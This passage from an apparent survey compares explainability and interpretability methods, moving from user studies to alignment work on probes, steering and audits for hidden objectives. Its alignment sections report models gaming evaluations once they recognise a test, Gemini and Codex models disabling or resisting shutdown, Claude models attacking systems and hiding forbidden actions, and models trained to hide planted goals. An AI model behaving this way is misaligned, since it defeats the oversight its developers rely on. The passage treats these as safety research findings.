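| Map that ignores the model | – | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

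With Grad-CAM, people predicted the wolf model's output correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 62% without explanations. Classifying the methods as gradient-based or perturbation-based would not have helped anyone choose one, because occlusion, the only perturbation-based method, scored within the range of the gradient-based methods on all three tasks. Plain gradients tied for last on the wolf task and for first on the leaf task.

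None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because attribution methods show which parts of an image influence a model, but not which properties of those parts matter. A heat map that highlights a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model is using the ear's shape, size or colour. Consistent with this, they found that the methods were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. If they are right, a method's category does predict something useful here, because feature attribution as a whole is a bad choice when two classes differ only in fine detail. But the experiment didn't test methods from other categories, so it can't show that a different kind of explanation would have worked.

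### More recent evidence

These experiments are several years old, but *WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) summarises later work in much the same way. It reports that explanation methods seem effective for debugging and validating models but have had mixed results in helping people make decisions. The mixed results fit the fraud experiments. The positive view of debugging is harder to reconcile with the work on spurious signals, unless developers usually have some idea of what they are looking for.

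*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a success at debugging. Using heat maps, Stefanowski's team found that image classifiers linked neckties with gender and often labelled people wearing neckties as not smiling. The team then used methods that stop a network from using a concept, and most of these improved standard measures of fairness. The example has a clear goal and a measure of success, but it doesn't compare heat maps with other ways of finding the fault. If the team had already suspected neckties, it could have compared error rates for people with and without them.

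Stefanowski also reports a survey in which 148 people picked the best explanations of animal pictures. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a picture with learned examples, scored highest with 1,045 points, ahead of ACE (763) and RISE (643). People tended to prefer explanations that highlighted the features they expected, such as a tiger's stripes. The survey measured what people like, which may differ from what helps them, as the fraud analysts' confidence suggests.

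### Do the results carry over to other tasks?

Perhaps the most serious objection to goal-driven evaluation is that its results may apply only to the task tested. A developer who ran Colin and colleagues' test on wolves, chose Grad-CAM and then used it for leaves would have done fairly well, with a utility of 1.10 when the best method scored 1.13. But a developer who tested on leaves, chose plain gradients and then used them for wolves would have got 1.06 instead of 1.34. In the fraud experiments, the results changed even though the people, company and methods stayed the same.

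Doshi-Velez and Kim anticipated this problem. They imagined a table recording how well people did each real task with each method. With enough entries, researchers could look for groups of similar tasks and predict which methods would suit a new one, much as online shops predict what a customer will like from other customers' purchases. They listed properties that might make tasks similar, including whether the user needs a local or a global explanation, and the user's available time and expertise. They also called for a common taxonomy, but treated its axes as hypotheses to test, which implies that researchers should derive the taxonomy from test results.

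Few studies are similar enough to fill in such a table. Leguy and colleagues found no clear trend towards standard procedures, and researchers rarely share the software they use to run their studies. Leguy and colleagues therefore built a free tool that lets researchers set up a study from a configuration file. The tool could make studies easier to repeat, but researchers would still have to agree on tasks and measures.

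Advice based on a taxonomy may also fail to carry over to new settings. A survey that recommends local methods for applicants assumes that the advice holds for all banks, models and applicants, usually without testing it on any.

### Cost and sample size

Amarasinghe and colleagues needed 3,500 decisions from professionals but had only three analysts, so they couldn't assign different analysts to different conditions. All three saw the order alone, then the score, then the explanations, so some of the changes may reflect practice. Among the explanations, they viewed SHAP first and the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the placebos.

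With 500 orders per condition and a fraud rate of 15%, each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent orders. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone but only 38% to 41% with the three explanation methods. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a real effect, and a difference that large would matter to a retailer.

The three analysts were the only people available to do this job for the retailer. They are a poor sample of fraud analysts in general, but the retailer only needed to know what would help its own analysts.

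Simpler tasks are much cheaper. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task costs about $50, since each participant earned $1.40 for a few minutes' work. But participants in these tasks predict a model's output, which people rarely have to do in their jobs. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which how well people did on that kind of task didn't predict how much explanations helped them with a real decision.

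Another way to save money is to replace the participants with programs. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a program on the same information a participant would see, such as the data, the prediction and the explanation, and measure how often it answers correctly on new cases. If a program trained for the task can't find the answer from an explanation, a person probably can't either. Chen and colleagues suggest using these simulated users to choose which methods to test with real people.

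*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied this approach to the fraud task and found no significant difference between LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which agrees with the human study. This is weak support, because any test with too little data would also find no difference. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, notes that simulated users have reproduced some large differences between explanations, but concludes that these users can't yet replace people, whose cognitive biases affect their decisions. For instance, a simulated analyst wouldn't have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

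### When the goal is unclear or the measures conflict

Goals can also be hard to specify. The fraud analysts said their managers often change their priorities, for example during busy periods like Black Friday. Amarasinghe and colleagues couldn't tell from the data how often blocked customers complete their purchase another way, so they assumed that half do. A retailer with different figures might rank the conditions differently.

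Doshi-Velez and Kim's own argument makes this problem worse, because they say people need explanations precisely when they can't fully specify what they want from a model. A bank that could write down exactly what it meant by "fair" could test its model for fairness directly and might not need an explanation. Testing explanation methods against a goal seems to require the same specification that was missing.

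A test needs only one case in which the right answer is known, and researchers can create one. Adebayo and colleagues planted a few faults in a classifier and checked whether people noticed them, without having to define every possible fault. The bank could train a copy of its network to penalise one neighbourhood, then see which explanations help auditors detect the penalty. However, real faults may be subtler than planted ones, and the methods in that study were less reliable for a blurred background than for a visible tag.

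The bank can test explanations against the refused applicant's goal without waiting a year to see whether she qualifies. It can show people in her position different explanations, ask which changes they would make, and run the network on the changed applications.

Automatic measures avoid the cost of studies with people, but they often conflict. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests on X-rays, guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 sanity checks, was the best at highlighting a tag that the classifier relied on. It was also the most likely to highlight a tag that the classifier ignored. A developer who used only one of these measures would rank it first or last, depending on which one they used.

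Stefanowski describes similar conflicts between measures of counterfactual explanations, such as how small the change is and how realistic the result would be. Researchers who propose a new method tend to report better scores on the measures it was designed to improve. Stefanowski suggests generating counterfactuals with several methods and discarding any that another counterfactual beats on at least one measure and at least matches on the rest. A formula can then pick one of those that remain, but it may give some measures less weight than the applicant would.

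Colin and colleagues found that a popular measure of faithfulness didn't predict utility. Some of the least useful methods even had some of the best faithfulness scores. Faithfulness still matters, since an unfaithful explanation can mislead anyone. The measure may have been poor, or people may have been unable to use what the more faithful maps contained.

Some researchers object to involving users at all. Nauta and colleagues describe their argument: people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so involving them would penalise methods that reveal something surprising about a model. This objection is good against surveys that ask people which explanation they prefer, but much weaker against experiments that measure performance, because a participant who likes a misleading explanation of the wolf model will still predict its outputs badly.

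### Comparing taxonomies with tests

Someone also has to decide which methods to test. Amarasinghe and colleagues compared three feature attribution methods, so their results don't show whether counterfactuals would have helped the analysts. Adebayo and colleagues tested a wider range in their user study, with one method from each of three categories. But a single method may not represent its category well, as the differences among gradient-based methods show. A taxonomy could therefore help researchers draw up a varied list of candidates, even if it can't show which one is best.

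None of these experiments compares people who chose a method from a taxonomy with people who chose one by running a test. A study that did would need several tasks with clear measures of success, such as finding a planted fault, predicting a model's output and changing a refused application so that it succeeds. Researchers would randomly assign developers to three groups and ask each developer to choose a method for every task. One group would choose as developers normally do, another would use a taxonomy, and the third would have a small budget for a trial with a few users. Developers in any group could choose to show no explanation.

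A separate set of participants would then do each task with each method. Let $u(t,m)$ be how well they do on task $t$ with method $m$, measured on the same scale for every task, and let $c(t)$ be the method that a developer chose. Over a set of tasks $T$, the developer's average loss from not choosing the best method is

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\Bigl[\max_m u(t,m) - u(t,c(t))\Bigr]$$

If the taxonomy group lost less than the group that chose as usual, the taxonomy would have helped. If it also did about as well as the group that ran trials, the taxonomy would be the better option, because consulting it takes less work than running a study. The researchers should use different participants for the trials and the final measurements. Otherwise a method that did well in a trial by luck would keep that advantage in the final comparison.

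Testing six methods and a no-explanation condition on six tasks, with 30 people for each combination, would take 1,260 participants, slightly more than Colin and colleagues recruited. That would be affordable for simplified tasks with members of the public, but not for tasks that need fraud analysts or doctors. The same data would also show whether methods in the same category tend to help with the same tasks, as they must if people are to use a taxonomy to choose a method.

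## What has guided method choice in alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They need to decide how to detect a harmful property while a model is in use, how to find a hidden objective before release, how to trace the cause of bad behaviour, and which methods deserve years of research. They have directly compared methods several times, which is rare elsewhere in explainable AI, and at least one large team changed its plans partly because of the results.

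The most promising axis for these decisions is *access*, or how much of a model a method needs. *Black-box* methods need only the model's input and output text, including any reasoning it writes down, while *white-box* methods also need its internals. This is close to the older distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Access would help people choose among the methods they can run only if it predicted which of them work better.

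### Detecting a problem that has a name

A company that wants to flag messages in which users ask its chatbot for help with something harmful could train a probe on labelled messages, or look for features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that respond to such requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They had put a lot of work into SAEs, and wanted to test them on a task that people outside interpretability cared about and where SAEs might have an advantage.

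An ordinary probe gives each message a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the full list of activations at one layer, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples. A sparse probe uses only $k$ of the SAE's features, $z_j$:

$$s = \sum_{j \in K} w_j z_j + b, \qquad |K| = k$$

Smith and colleagues expected a sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar messages because a probe with so few features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

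They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but only asked the model to do something harmless with it, such as count its words. The 3,850 test prompts used different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A sparse probe on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary probe on activations rebuilt from the SAE's features. That probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the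 SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

The SAE also helped the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in their formatting, for instance in whether they ended with brackets. They removed these differences before the comparison. Without this help, the ordinary probe might have learned the formatting and done worse, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

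Smith and colleagues thought no single negative result should count for much, since nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But other teams were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs improve a set of existing detection methods. SAEs did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to the other methods didn't consistently improve results. Simpler methods could also find spurious correlations about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says the researchers were "tricked by promising results" several times, and that the improvement disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong alternative.

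*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on many concepts, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. One of its simplest detectors takes the average activations for texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average for texts that don't. This detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did, even though the benchmark took its concepts from the published labels of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs.

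Probes and SAEs both need access to the model's internals, so differences in access can't explain any of these results. Sharkey and colleagues' axis does separate the two methods, because a probe starts with a concept and an SAE starts with the network's components.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report a similar pattern for single neurons. They chose neurons without labelled examples, based on what activated each one and how it affected the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

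The axis would have predicted the winner on familiar prompts, where a method trained on labels has an obvious advantage. On unfamiliar prompts, Smith and colleagues knew exactly how the two methods differed and still expected the SAE to generalise better. The difference mattered, but they needed the experiment to learn which method it favoured.

### Changing what a model does

AxBench also tests *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations as it runs:

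$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction associated with some concept, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to push along it. The task was to make the model include a given concept in its answers while still following instructions. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, ahead of every white-box method, and SAEs again did poorly. A team that chose a method by how much access to the model it uses, assuming that more is better, would have picked a worse one.

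*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this *evaluation awareness* from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

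Making the tests more realistic would have been a black-box alternative, but the model could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to do this. SAEs did no better than ordinary steering vectors here either. Nanda and colleagues couldn't think of another method they expected to beat steering. They warn that a steering vector might contain something related to misalignment and so cause the behaviour it seems to uncover, although they doubt that this happened here.

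Both tasks involve steering a model towards or away from a known concept. In AxBench, nothing in the task would make the model resist a plain request, whereas Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested. How the model responds to a request seems to matter more here than the method's category.

### Looking for a hidden objective

An auditor who checks a model before release may not know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic deliberately created such a case. They taught a language model about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that it had only read about.

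Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them, they used SAEs, searched the training data and tried to provoke the behaviour through prompts. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

Access predicted which teams would succeed, but only one team had black-box access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data. Nanda and colleagues suspect that access to the data explains much of the difference. A small fraction of the data was obviously suspicious documents about reward models, so some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate search for them. Marks and colleagues themselves found that searching the data by meaning worked well without any interpretability method. Companies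 have the training data for their own models, but the data may not contain documents that describe a real fault.

A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. The researchers trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to regulating AI, which the models don't admit to when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools, and the researchers compared its success rates. The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation. These tools need no more access to the model than the unsuccessful team had in the earlier experiment.

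The result also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made audits harder still. An auditor wouldn't know which of these cases a real model resembled. Nanda and colleagues have a related concern that researchers who use artificially constructed models can end up studying quirks that don't generalise, but they welcome models built to have one specific property.

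Three months after AuditBench appeared, a new white-box tool did well at auditing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy turns an activation into a description in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description:

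$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$. It does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they became more informative as training went on. On an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with the baseline methods, and could succeed without seeing the training data. In this case, reading the model's internals could replace searching the data, a possibility that the experiment with four teams could not test.

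These descriptions also helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers corroborated these findings with other methods.

Other kinds of access can matter too. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a modified model with the same neuron in the original, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison requires both versions. "White-box" is therefore too broad a label for planning an audit, because it applies whether or not the auditor has the original model or the training data.

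The table sets out what worked best in each comparison.

| Task | What worked best | Access it needs | Did people know what to look for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | Ordinary probe | Internals | Yes |
| Steering towards a concept (AxBench) | Prompting | Text only | Yes |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness | Steering vector | Internals | Yes |
| Finding one planted objective, four human teams | Several techniques | All three successful teams had weights and training data | No |
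| Finding 14 hidden behaviours in 56 models | Generating varied prompts | Text only | No |
| Automated audit of a misaligned model | Descriptions of activations | Internals | No |

Methods that need only text won two of the six comparisons, one where people knew what to look for and one where they didn't. So neither the access a method needs nor what people knew at the start predicts the winner across tasks, and considering both together doesn't help much. The white-box win in the last row also depended on a tool that didn't exist when Sheshadri and colleagues made their comparison, and a ranking of the two categories can only cover the methods invented so far.

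### Tracing the cause of bad behaviour

When a model does something alarming, its developers need to know whether it had a bad motive or had misunderstood. Nanda and colleagues investigated a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems at a computer terminal. The model received a message that the computer would shut it down when it requested the next problem. It sometimes found and disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

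White-box methods took a lot of compute to run on a model of that size, so the team began by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before acting. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. The team tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini then complied every time, and the team ended its investigation.

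The explanation may not hold for other models. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given the clearer prompt. Nobody tried the white-box methods on Gemini, so the case is evidence that a low-effort method can be enough, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

Reading the chain of thought works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this method is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring has become more urgent.

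This is the best example of an axis guiding a decision in alignment research. Nobody could have used access to predict which method would win a particular comparison. But methods that rely on what a model writes may all get worse as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and a team can use the axis to avoid depending on a single kind of evidence. The white-box replacements are still unproven. Anthropic's team already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but says that these tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

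### Two teams change their plans

The choice of research direction is the hardest to test, because it may take years to learn whether it was right. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda and colleagues explain that the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding, while near-complete understanding still seemed far away. They had found, for example, that the reconstruction error of smaller SAEs contains concepts that larger ones capture, so it isn't just noise.

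The team also regrets how it measured progress. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct activations from a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. The team learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks such as detecting harmful requests, and doubts that it could have confidently decided to cut back on SAE research without those tests.

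Their new process starts with a *North Star*, a goal that would help make powerful future AI safe, such as catching a model that is scheming against its developers. Since they can rarely study that goal directly, they choose a proxy task on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star. A lie detector that only notices open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. They try prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought before anything more elaborate. They aim to find out within two weeks whether a research direction is working.

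This process doesn't involve looking up a method's category. Nanda and colleagues do offer a small taxonomy, which sorts research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding. The work on suppressing evaluation awareness used internals, but mainly for control. The work on reading Gemini's chain of thought aimed at understanding but didn't use internals. The team once required both properties and now accepts either. Its members used to think working with internals was inherently more rigorous, but experience changed their minds.

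The team gives one piece of advice that resembles a rule from a taxonomy. SAEs are good for discovering unexpected things, such as a model's representations of which people and places it knows facts about, but once researchers know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset for it. This advice closely follows Sharkey and colleagues' axis, but the team arrived at it by running comparisons, after initially expecting the opposite.

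Nobody has compared the results of teams that use proxy tasks throughout their research with those of teams that don't. One of the examples that Nanda and colleagues admire most, the work on evaluation awareness by Lindsey's team at Anthropic, doesn't quite fit this approach. Lindsey told them that objective tasks were useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, when the team mostly followed its curiosity.

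A year later, Lindsey announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team shifted partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to get, while translating activations into text was going well.

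But Lindsey's opening reasons are mostly about what other people at the company need. Claude models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators had to find out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation had prompted the action, and explain this to the public. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. DeepMind's reasons are more about how particular methods had performed.

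Nanda and colleagues also argued that practical work of this kind was neglected. The Shallow Review (2025), a survey of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked on it full time, compared with 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. The estimates are rough, and at least one researcher is listed under both areas, but they support the claim that most of the effort was going elsewhere.

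### The case for aiming at full understanding

Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. One of Gao's arguments is that several explanations can fit a model's outward behaviour, especially if the model might be scheming. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger lets the programmer see at once that several assumptions were wrong.

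Gao also argues that very capable AI will probably look quite different from today's models, and that a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. A method could therefore do well on every current proxy task and still fail on the models that matter most. Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They say people can optimise too hard for a proxy, and advise regularly asking how it might differ from the real goal. But they think the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. If they are wrong, much of the other experimental work on safety would lose value too.

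One reader of Gao's essay added that if developers use a signal to find bad behaviour and then train against it, the model may learn to hide the signal. Full understanding might be more reliable, because developers could find and correct the cause of the behaviour.

Gao thinks ambitious research can still use measurement. Researchers can test whether they understand a feature by writing an explanation of when it activates, predicting its activations from the explanation alone, and replacing the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should work as well as before. They can test a circuit by replacing activations in ways that should make no difference if their account of the circuit is correct, then checking that the model's performance doesn't drop.

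Every existing method currently scores zero on the strictest tests that Gao's field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. That leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but a paper that meets a stricter standard may report less impressive results.

A 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which have 64 channels each and more than 1,500 in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the 2022 study explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new models to be easier to understand. In the terms of the older taxonomies, this compares a post-hoc method with an ante-hoc one. Gao acknowledges that this makes the results harder to compare, but expects that the technique can be extended to existing models.

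Another reader objected that full understanding is probably impossible because a capable model contains more detail about the world than a person could hold in mind. Even answering one specific question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. The reader still wanted this work to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different systems.

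Gao's measures also can't show whether a model's bad behaviour lies in the part an explanation misses. If an explanation preserves 90% of the model's performance, the bad behaviour might be in the other 10%. DeepMind's team couldn't answer the same question about SAEs. A proxy task, such as finding a planted objective, has the advantage of a known answer. The two kinds of test check different things, so a method that passed both would be more convincing than one that passed only one.

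Research from late 2026 has strengthened the ambitious side. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers turned to SAEs because they misread the early evidence. They had found almost no neurons that made sense in the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

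Cammarata calls the wider argument a working hypothesis. Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire have begun to test it on language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that people can describe individual neurons concisely and predict when they will activate. The researchers check the descriptions in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activations, much as Gao recommends. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in this work during talks about buying Goodfire or forming a partnership.

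If Cammarata is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons directly, so the failure of SAEs is weaker evidence against full understanding being possible than it seemed in 2025. Still, interpretable neurons aren't necessarily the best tools for a given job. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, interpretable neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but a company that wanted to detect harmful text and had labelled examples would usually have done better to train a classifier.

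### Guidance on choosing

Barez and colleagues give more explicit guidance in their survey, which includes a decision framework for choosing among its six research orientations, advice on which methods suit which safety applications, and a five-dimension framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. They also ask whether understanding how models work makes the models safer, which matters to anyone deciding how to spend research time.

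The decision framework takes up less than one of the main text's roughly 128 pages. The advice on matching methods to applications, and on getting from an orientation to a method, fits on one page. That is enough room for reasoned advice, but hardly for an experiment on whether people who follow it choose better. The evaluation framework gets about eight pages, including a protocol for using the five dimensions together and a discussion of its limitations.

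Barez and colleagues describe the evaluation framework as a proposal. It is meant for judging claims, so its five dimensions are of little use until a researcher has applied a method and got a result. The framework could keep a team from trusting a bad explanation, but not from trying the wrong method first. The survey comes with code that reproduces key findings from the methods it covers. Readers can use the code to check that a method works as described, but not to check that the guidance picks the right method.

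Two of the open problems the survey lists directly affect its own advice: when mechanistic understanding is necessary, and how far proxies can be trusted. A team would need to answer both to choose between the pragmatic and ambitious orientations.
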